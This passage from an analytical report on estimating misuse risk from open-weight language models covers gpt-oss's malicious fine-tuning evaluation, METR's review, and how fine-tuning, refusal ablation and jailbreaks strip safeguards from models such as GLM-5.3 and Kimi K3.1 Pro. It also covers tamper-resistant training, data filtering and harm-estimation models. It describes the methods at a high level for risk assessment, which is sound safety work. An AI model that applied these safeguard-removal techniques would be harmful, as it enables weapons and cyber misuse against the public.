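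For cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison. The study can therefore support a claim about absolute cyber capability in mid-2025, but not one about whether gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do with open models.

The baseline also changed during OpenAI's evaluation. SecureBio had found the tuned version of gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model at the time. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to its own tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal risk fell without any change to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and urged developers to consider absolute risk too.

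The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, goes further and concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited". That may well be right, but the experiments measured test scores, which are not enough on their own to calculate expected harm. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack.

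### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its methods before the release. METR considered only whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, not whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. The early results METR saw came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had used the method on first.

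METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. According to the model card, all the outside reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

The review improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to that test, stated its assumptions about the adversary explicitly, and reported more clearly which failures came from refusals. METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented.

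The sixth recommendation was to have clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry before testing, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had set them.

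OpenAI could have published the thresholds and then explained any departure from them. This would have left room for judgement, which can be useful because a mechanical rule could give the wrong answer if a test turned out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did. For companies whose tests keep changing, METR suggests the compromise of updating the thresholds regularly and showing them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the relevant tests. Without something like this, outsiders have to take the second step of OpenAI's argument on trust.

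METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a threshold-related comparison of the draft and published versions of the study. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

METR was not asked what would happen if someone richer than the study's imagined adversary improved the model, and the study's threat model excluded that case. This limit matters especially for open weights, because once they are released, a biology start-up, for example, could retrain gpt-oss at great expense for legitimate research and publish the result for anyone to build on.

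### How many developers run such tests

Very few developers had reported testing modified versions of their open models by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released open language models that year. They found tests of a modified version only for gpt-oss, and none for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 or the other six. They also found none in the documentation for the image and video models they checked, several of which people commonly use to make deepfakes. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may run tests without reporting them.

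Since then, experts have increasingly agreed that developers should run these tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, assessing the worst case for an open model requires examining it under malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before release. Their framework has some credibility with developers because Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, helped write it. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine models without reported tests in 2025. For GLM-5.3, the company let vetted security partners evaluate the model first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This release was more cautious, but those evaluations did not necessarily include malicious fine-tuning.

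It is much less clear how far developers have followed in practice. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that major developers were adopting protections against tampering, but their example was again gpt-oss. The count by Casper and colleagues predates most of the open models that Amazon (2026) compared with its new Ergo model in December, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4. An assessor therefore has to check each model's documentation for tests of modified versions, and should not accept a low rate of harmful answers from the released version as a substitute.

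Developers have no standard method for running these tests. Casper and colleagues describe two recent toolkits, but neither covers every way of modifying a model. Most research looks at fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, prune or compress the weights, or train a second model on the first one's answers. Results can change with the settings of a single training run, and testing every combination would cost too much. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure an attack by its training steps, the compute it uses or the effort involved. A developer could exploit this by choosing attacks that its model resists.

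### What to record

Because methods vary so much, a capability score means little without a record of how the assessor got it. The record should start with the adversary's budget, stated as a specific figure because a range like "seven figures" is too broad. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A seven-figure budget could therefore be anything from about a quarter of that cost to more than double it. At the top of that range, only a lack of expertise would stop the adversary from building the model from scratch. The record should also give the skills and data the adversary is assumed to have.

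The assessor should next describe elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability, by listing the kinds of modification tried, the amount of training, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts allowed per task. The list should also include methods that failed and methods nobody tried, so that readers can judge how far the model's true maximum might be above its score. Reporting separate scores for the released model, a version that no longer refuses and the fully tuned version also helps. The version that no longer refuses is the best guide to what novices will soon be able to download.

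The baseline models need the same treatment as the new one. If fine-tuning every rival costs too much, the assessor could fine-tune only the strongest, or state which way the unequal treatment is likely to bias the result. TechInformed describes a government evaluation of the open model Kimi K3 in which the testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models they compared it with. This compares raw ability fairly, but it does not show what the public can get from those closed models.

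Each score, and each difference between scores, needs a confidence interval. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their intervals are several percentage points wide. Suppose that two models score three points apart and that each score has an independent margin of error of five points either way. The margin on the difference is the square root of 5² + 5², or about seven points, so the lower-scoring model could really be anywhere from four points ahead to ten points behind. These intervals cover only the randomness of testing, so the assessor should separately judge, with reasons, how likely it is that a more skilled attacker would have got more out of the model.

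## Deciding how much credit safeguards deserve

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, an open model from August 2026, refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests when researchers at Anthropic tested it. They then altered a copy of the weights, and the altered model refused only 2% to 12% of such requests and did no worse on science questions. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of the alteration at about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400.

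One team can remove GLM-5.3's refusals for everyone else, so it would be a mistake to cut the model's expected harm by 90% because of them. But some safeguards are much harder to remove than others, and those deserve some credit.

### What is left after a download

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers can no longer apply monitoring, classifiers and bans universally after a model's weights are released. Z.AI can still apply them to its own hosted service, as can any other company that hosts the model. But a user blocked by one host can switch to a laxer one or to private hardware, so these safeguards deserve credit only for stopping people who would not bother to switch. They probably prevent a good deal of casual misuse but very little planned misuse.

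Filters that a developer publishes alongside the weights mostly protect people who choose to use them. In 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A business that adds it to a customer chatbot will have fewer accidents, and the assessor can count that reduction.

Labels on AI-generated content have the same weakness. The developer of a closed model can watermark everything its service produces. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model themselves can skip this step, and can fine-tune or edit the weights to remove a watermark built into them. Estimates of fraud or disinformation therefore shouldn't rely on platforms being able to recognise an open model's output.

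The other safeguards are inside the weights, so every copy has them at first:

| Safeguard | After the download | What it takes to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, bans | Gone, unless a host applies its own | Running the model privately |
| Content labels | Remain only if built into the weights | Fine-tuning or editing the weights |
| Refusal training | In every copy | A few dozen examples, or an edit to the weights |
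| Tamper-resistant training | In every copy | Uncertain; sometimes only a different fine-tuning setup |
| Filtering of training data | Knowledge missing from every copy | Specialist material and the skill to train on it, or a source the model can consult |

### How little it takes to undo refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's open Llama 2 had the same weakness.

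Fine-tuning the models on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, though to a lesser extent. Someone who adapts a model for a legitimate purpose can therefore damage its safeguards without noticing. If that person publishes the adapted model or builds a public service on it, malicious users can exploit the damage. An assessor who counts only people who want to remove safeguards will miss some of the copies with weakened safeguards.

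The early experiments showed that refusals are easy to remove, but not how much danger they had prevented. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They tested ten models from two open families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards in two ways. One was fine-tuning, in the harshest case on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other was refusal ablation, which edits the weights, without training, to suppress the internal signal that accompanies a refusal.

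No public test asks for real weapons instructions and marks the answers, and publishing one would itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiplied two measurements:

*Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × share of related knowledge questions it answers correctly*

For the first, they used 1,111 AI-written questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and another AI model judged whether each answer complied. For the second, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test relevant knowledge.

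In the biology tests, the released Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The safeguards made the models refuse but barely affected their biology knowledge. With or without safeguards, the smallest Llama answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%.

The safety gap widened with model size in both families. In the released models, low compliance kept the product of accuracy and compliance below 0.05 at nearly every size, although one 70-billion-parameter Llama complied more often than the rest. At 95% compliance, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest Llama and 0.81 for the largest. These figures understate the widening because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. After correcting for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model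 and 80% for the largest, so the gap roughly doubles from smallest to largest.

As Dombrowski and colleagues define the gap, it widens with model size almost automatically, since bigger models know more while refusals keep the measured danger of the released versions near zero at every size. The widening still matters, because an assessor who tested only the released versions would see no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest. The safety scores of more capable models depend more on safeguards that users can remove.

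The absolute values deserve less trust than the trend. A model might answer harmless multiple-choice questions well and still give poor instructions for an attack, which would make the product too high. Both families also date from 2024 and had fairly simple safeguards.

Removing safeguards might still have a downside for an attacker if it damaged the model. Dombrowski and colleagues tested for such damage with harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but refusal ablation made almost no difference. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that removing refusals makes a model worse.

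*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) extends these findings to a much more capable system. The Anthropic team reports getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. According to Vonk, the 64% came from a cover story about an authorised security exercise, and only the 100% required changing the weights. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk rightly notes that the paper's conclusions suit the company's business. But anyone with the hardware can repeat the experiment, which is a stronger check than outsiders usually have on a company's claims about a rival.

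| Experiment | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Followed nearly any harmful instruction |
| Dombrowski and colleagues: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | 51 examples, or no training at all | Compliance rose from under 5% to as much as 95% (Llama 3, biology) |
| Fasano and colleagues: GLM-5.3 | About $4,400 | Refusals fell from over 90% to 2–12% |

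The models differ enormously in size and the researchers used different methods, so the rise from $0.20 to $4,400 doesn't show that refusals have become harder to remove. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need only about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Either sum is small for a criminal group that expects to earn $2 million from one successful attack, the loss assumed for novices in the opening example.

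### Training a model to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), the developer simulates attacks during training and looks for weights from which those attacks make little progress. RepNoise (Rosati et al., 2024) is meant to scramble the internal patterns a model uses to represent harmful material, so that an attacker has less to recover.

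Both safeguards looked durable in their inventors' tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could defeat them. They concluded that such tests easily mislead people into thinking a safeguard is more durable than it is. In response, Dombrowski and colleagues designed their toolkit to search for effective settings automatically.

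An attacker needs only one fine-tuning run that works and can keep trying in private, so a safeguard has to withstand every run that someone might try. A developer's report that a safeguard survived 1,000 training steps is evidence about the runs the developer tried. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering sufficiently burdensome.

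A safeguard still deserves some credit in an estimate if it makes its own removal more expensive. If it raised the cost of removal from $4,400 to $4 million, far fewer people could afford to remove it. But the assessor should take the cost from the cheapest successful attack anyone has found, and should give a new method little credit until people other than its inventors have tried to break it.

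### Knowledge the model never learned

Developers have found it hard to remove knowledge that a model gained in pre-training, so some filter out dangerous documents before training begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) rates this filtering as the hardest current safeguard for users to undo.

The best evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. These filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after pre-training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated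 abilities. Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

The attack that the models resisted required little computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights require about 12 billion billion operations. One H100 chip running at typical efficiency would need roughly nine hours, which costs less than $20 at the $2 an hour used earlier. The text is much harder to obtain. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens would fill more than 2,000 books, and the attacker would have to find that much specialist material and know which of it to trust. The protection comes mainly from the scarcity of data and expertise, so it does much more against a novice than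 against a state laboratory with its own archive.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied at run time, for instance through a search tool. Resistance to fine-tuning does not prevent this, because a model can explain a paper it was never trained on if a user pastes it in. An assessor should therefore test a filtered model with web access and with relevant documents supplied to it. Filtering deserves the most credit for information that is hard to find anywhere, and hardly any for information that a search engine returns.

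How well filtering works also depends on the subject. In their review of this research, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but filtering for general tendencies, such as toxic language, or for narrow scientific topics does not. A model may work out a narrow topic from what it knows about the surrounding field, although nobody yet has a good theory of when this happens. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking, which requires most of the same knowledge as defending a network.

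The main disappointing case for data filtering is gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues describe OpenAI's filtering of its biology data as ineffective, based on the company's own tests. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied at run time, which fits the tuned model's gains from web browsing. The filter may also have been too narrow, or a much larger model may need stricter filtering than the paper's model, which has 6.9 billion weights. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation applies, because developers' documentation often leaves out how much data they removed.

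The case for filtering rests on fewer independent judgements than the number of documents suggests. Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, led the review that assesses it favourably and was one of three lead writers of the Singapore Consensus. His many co-authors are well placed to object, so the overlap does not justify dismissing the finding, but it is a reason to want another group to repeat the experiment on a model close in size to the models people now download.

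### GLM-5.2: almost nothing to credit

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found almost no safeguards in GLM-5.2, a leading open model that Z.AI released in June 2026. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

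CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, reached a slightly milder verdict. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed users to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The safeguards blocked some biology questions, though fewer than American models' safeguards did, and users who hosted the model themselves could bypass them. The two findings on biology are compatible if CAISI's questions were more openly harmful than SaferAI's. An assessor shouldn't assume that a refusal rate measured on one set of questions applies to another.

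GLM-5.2 is not an outlier among open models. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the safeguards on recent ones largely failed to impede its evaluations, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, but in an estimate of serious misuse it deserves almost the same credit as a model that never refuses. Removing its refusals costs the first person to do it a few thousand dollars, and people who download that person's copy pay nothing. The refusals do discourage people who would misuse a model on impulse, and they prevent some accidents, so it would be reasonable to credit them in estimates of those harms.

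SaferAI's result makes one step of the assessment easier. When a model refuses nothing, its score as released shows what it can do without refusals. The assessor only has to estimate how much the score would rise with further training or better tools.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a measured cut of unknown durability

In October 2026, Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open releases to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

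Moonshot also measured the effect, which few developers have done in public. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the reductions scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Comparing two versions of the same model is a good design because it isolates the effect of the filtering. Outsiders had no such pair of scores for gpt-oss.

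Filtering has a modest effect. The filtered model fails about twice as often (19% of the time, against 9.5%), but it still succeeds at 81% of tasks and outperforms its predecessor. An attacker who can retry may lose even less. If each attempt independently had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but a 9.5-point drop in test score does not imply an equal drop in successful attacks.

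No one appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing ability, but there are reasons to suspect it would. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the model's size that it is built on the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may have learned a lot about hacking before Moonshot removed anything, and recovering knowledge is easier than teaching it from nothing. The coding skills the model kept would also help. Material on computer security is much easier to find than material on biological weapons, so the scarcity that protected the models in *Deep Ignorance* would hardly apply. On the other hand, OpenAI's extra training on hacking challenges improved gpt-oss very little, though gpt-oss is a different model and OpenAI was not trying to restore something that filtering had removed.

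K3.1 Pro's refusals offer no second line of defence. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short piece of text each time. They used no fine-tuning, so their result doesn't test how durable the data removal is.

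### A rule for the estimate

These experiments support recording each safeguard as the cost and skill needed to remove it. An entry might read, "An experienced team can remove the refusals for about $1,200, by Anthropic's estimate of September 2026." A risk calculation can use that figure, and the date shows when it needs checking. An entry that reads only "The model has refusal training" gives no information about risk. For data filtering, the entry should also state what an attacker would have to collect and whether the model regains the ability when given the documents.

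The assessor should then count that cost once for all users together, because, as Tse and colleagues note, one tampered copy can reach many people. The estimate therefore needs the chance that anyone will strip the model and share the result. If *n* people or teams are able to do it, and each has an independent chance *q* of doing it and publishing the copy within a year, then:

*Chance that a stripped copy becomes available = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

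Suppose that 200 teams could remove a model's refusals, and that each independently has a 2% chance of doing so and sharing the modified copy within a year. The chance that at least one copy appears that year is about 98%. If only five teams could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data, the same 2% gives about 10%. A safeguard protects the public mainly by keeping the number of teams that can undo it small, and a safeguard that costs only a few thousand dollars to undo doesn't keep that number small.

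An assessor can use this result to calculate expected harm. Suppose that novices would cause $20 million of harm a year with a stripped copy and $4 million with the safeguards intact. The expected harm is about $19.7 million with 200 capable teams, as for the model that merely refuses, and about $5.5 million with five, as for the well-filtered model. If the assessor instead assumed that only the 5% of novices who could strip the model on their own would have a stripped copy, the estimate would be $4.8 million in both cases. That is slightly too low for the well-filtered model, but it misses about three-quarters of the harm from the model that merely refuses.

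The inputs are guesses, and *q* is probably not the same for every safeguard. People have strong reasons to share a model without refusals, some of them innocent, and Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days. A state that had restored a model's knowledge of biological weapons would more likely keep the model secret. But a company might publish a similar model in good faith, as in the earlier case of a biology start-up retraining gpt-oss. The teams are also not independent, because a team that publishes its method makes the work easier for the others. These are reasons to use a range of values.

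Groups that can remove a safeguard themselves should be assessed separately, because they don't have to wait for someone to share a version without it. For them, the safeguard is worth only the money and time it takes to remove, weighed against what they hope to gain. Hardware remains a barrier for everyone. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre machines whether or not it refuses requests, so the estimate should include the cost of running it, but count that cost as a result of the model's size rather than as a safeguard.

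Closed models need the same scrutiny when they serve as the baseline. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two of the three attacks were impossible because Anthropic's service gives customers no access to the weights and does not let them write the start of the model's reasoning. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and other closed models have done worse. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone can share a jailbreak, so the effort of finding one also counts only once. But a closed developer can block it, and then somebody has to find another.

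Suppose the closed version's safeguards in the example would let through 30% of the $20 million, or $6 million a year. Publishing a version whose refusals are easy to remove then adds $13.7 million. An assessor who treated the closed version as perfectly safe would put the increase at $19.7 million, wrongly attributing to openness the $6 million of harm that the closed service would have allowed anyway.

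An assessor can include Kimi K3.1 Pro in an estimate on the same terms, provided they keep its two scores separate. For groups able to retrain the model, the prudent figure is 90.5%, the score of the unfiltered version, until someone shows that fine-tuning falls short of it. For everyone else, 81% is right only as long as nobody shares a restored copy, so the assessor has to state how likely such sharing is.

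## Estimating the harm from misuse

The earlier steps produce a test score for the modified model and the cost of removing its safeguards, but neither measures harm. To convert Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% or 90.5% on a hacking test into a yearly loss in dollars, an assessor has to estimate who would attack, how often, how much the model would help them, and how much each successful attack would cost.

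Two published approaches show how to estimate the harm from misuse. Murray and colleagues start from test scores, while Clymer and colleagues start from the time it takes to get around safeguards. Neither approach has a separate setting for open weights, but an assessor can add one to both.

### From test scores to yearly losses

Murray and colleagues applied their general method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small companies. A criminal crew of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a company's web application, copies and encrypts its files, and demands about $100,000. The method has six steps:

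1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities. The researchers favoured those that were common in the past, realistic and likely to change with AI. They ended up with nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.
2. Break each scenario into factors, which are the terms of the formula for expected harm, with a separate chance of success for each stage of the attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.
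3. Estimate every factor for the baseline without AI. To check the expert review of these estimates, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges with a record of how fast the best human team solved each, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programs that pay people to report them.
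5. Ask experts to link the indicators to the factors. For each factor they consider about five tasks of rising difficulty. If this were the hardest task an AI could reliably solve, what would the factor be? They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between. Then they discuss their answers and estimate again.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each one's probabilities depend on those feeding into it. Here the test scores feed the factors, and the factors feed the yearly loss. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. Thousands of repetitions give a spread of possible losses.

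An attack fails if any essential stage fails, so the network multiplies the stages' chances of success. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one stage certain to succeed, that figure doubles to about 6%, but if it raises all five stages to 80%, the figure rises to about 33%. An AI that is very good at one stage can therefore add less risk than one that is fairly good at all of them.

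### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the cyber study, and nine took part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

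They ran the models for two levels of ability, the best AI of October 2025 and an AI that could reliably solve every task in both tests. At the lower level, expected losses rose above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. At the higher level, they rose much further. Today's AI is probably closer to the higher level. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

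At the lower level, expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of the arithmetic. For quantities such as ransoms, the study uses a distribution with this average:

*Average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6*

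Suppose that without AI the lowest ransom is zero, the most likely is $1 million and the highest is $20 million, which gives an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely ransom to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million. The average drops to about $1.3 million, even though the expert expected larger ransoms. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

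The small-company scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, gives the best idea of how uncertain the results are. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two sets of estimates differed by less than 6% on average for probabilities, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low, so the eight scenarios without human estimates may seriously understate the risk.

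The human estimates were also heavily skewed. At least three-quarters of the simulated losses were below the average, so reporting the median as the expected harm would understate it. The experts' stated ranges did not reliably show who was likely to be wrong. An expert who disagrees with the group has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between disagreement and width averaged only 0.38.

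Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their results are reasonable evidence that AI raises expected losses from most of these attacks, but weak evidence of how much. The models also leave out new defences, which would lower the losses, and handle rare, enormous losses poorly. Murray and colleagues add in the methodology paper that if evaluators fail to bring out an AI's full ability, the risk estimates for every scenario will be too low.

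### Adding openness to the models

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open one. The study has no parameter for openness, so an open and a closed model with the same test scores get the same estimate of harm.

They suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out because determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time. An assessor who adds it should apply it only to the extra harm from AI, since attackers without access will still attack in the old way:

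*Average chance of success = unaided chance + share of attackers who get help × (chance with full help − unaided chance)*

Another option is to give the Bayesian network a distribution of test scores instead of a single score, to represent attackers who use different models. An assessor could assign 60% of attackers the score of the best open model and the rest a score of zero, then change the distribution to reflect a new release. This takes more work than using one multiplier, but it better handles a world with several open and closed models.

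### Counting the time that safeguards cost

Clymer and colleagues built a model in which safeguards matter. A hypothetical developer pays testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards of a closed AI assistant and records how long they take. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time the user would need to get past identity checks and open a new account.

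The model covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage per success, *D*. They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success, *p(t)*, grows with the time spent, *t*. The yearly risk is:

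*R = a × D × the average of p(t) over the times novices are willing to spend*

Safeguards slow the novice down. Let *Q* be the number of useful requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days. Let *E(r)* be the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. Then:

*p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days*

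Novices reach the same chance of success but take longer, and some give up first. The assistant's uplift is the yearly risk with it minus the yearly risk without it. The paper's formula for risk without the assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake. Used as printed, the formula could never produce a positive uplift.

Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year, that each attempt lasts six months and that a success causes $10 million in damage. Without AI, each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, so each attempt has a 1.2% chance and the yearly risk is $12 million. With an AI assistant that has no safeguards, each month adds one percentage point, which raises the chance to 6% and the yearly risk to $60 million. If the assistant has safeguards, and every month of useful work requires two more months of evading them,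 a six-month attempt includes only two months of useful work. The chance of success is then 2% and the yearly risk is $20 million. The safeguards therefore reduce the yearly risk added by the assistant from $48 million to $8 million.

If evasion took nine months for each useful month, the formula would give a chance of 0.6%, which is lower than the chance without AI. A sensible novice would then ignore the assistant, so the assessor should set the uplift to zero rather than report a negative one.

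With open weights, *E(r)* is close to zero as soon as somebody shares a copy without refusals. An attacker still needs time to download the copy and get it running, or to find someone who hosts it. Unlike the time spent dodging filters and bans, this delay does not grow with each request. If the delay is three days, the chance of success is about 5.9% and the uplift is $47 million, almost the same as with no safeguards.

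Clymer and colleagues also simulated the discovery of a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats a closed model's safeguards. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to cross the danger threshold because misuse attempts take time, so a developer that could respond within a month would have acted soon enough. After an open release, the developer cannot respond this way, and the risk keeps rising until it levels off at that of a model without safeguards.

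Some of the risk model's simplifications are a poor fit for open weights. It holds the number of attempts fixed, but an uncensored model might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. It also assumes that novices gain nothing from more than a set number of requests per day, but someone with a private copy can run it around the clock or train it further. An assessor should therefore take the success curve from a fine-tuned version of the open model and let the number of attempts vary.

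### Inputs that openness changes

Openness affects five inputs:

| Input | What to estimate | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get assistance | Share of attackers who can reach a working copy | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | Anyone with suitable hardware or a willing host |
| Successful requests | Share of harmful requests that get a useful answer | Refusals and filters limit it | Close to the model's full ability once someone removes the refusals |
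| Detection | Chance that someone notices the misuse of the AI and stops it | The developer can watch, ban and report users | Only a hosting company could notice, if there is one |
| Running cost | Money needed to use the model for a whole attempt | A subscription or a fee per use | Chips to buy or rent |
| Skill | Ability to set up the model and act on its answers | Little needed for setup | More needed, unless someone else hosts the model |

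The assessor needs to know the share of attackers who get help, which can be much higher than the share of requests that succeed. If a filter stops 98% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 50 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. If the developer bans the attacker after ten tries, the chance is about 18%. Real tries are not independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will probably block the next. Even so, a refusal rate is of little use without the number of tries an attacker can make.

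One way to combine the inputs is to multiply the share of attackers with enough money and skill by the share of those attackers who get useful answers, and then by the share of that smaller group whom nobody stops. If everyone has the money and skill to use a closed model, 12.5% get useful answers, and 80% of those avoid a ban, the result is 10%. If 80% can afford to run an open model, three-quarters of those can set it up, and they all get useful answers without being stopped, the result is 60%.

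### Specifying the attackers

These shares mean little until the assessor says who the attackers are. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found very uneven descriptions of attackers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft refers to "low-skilled" actors without defining the term, while the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attackers. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

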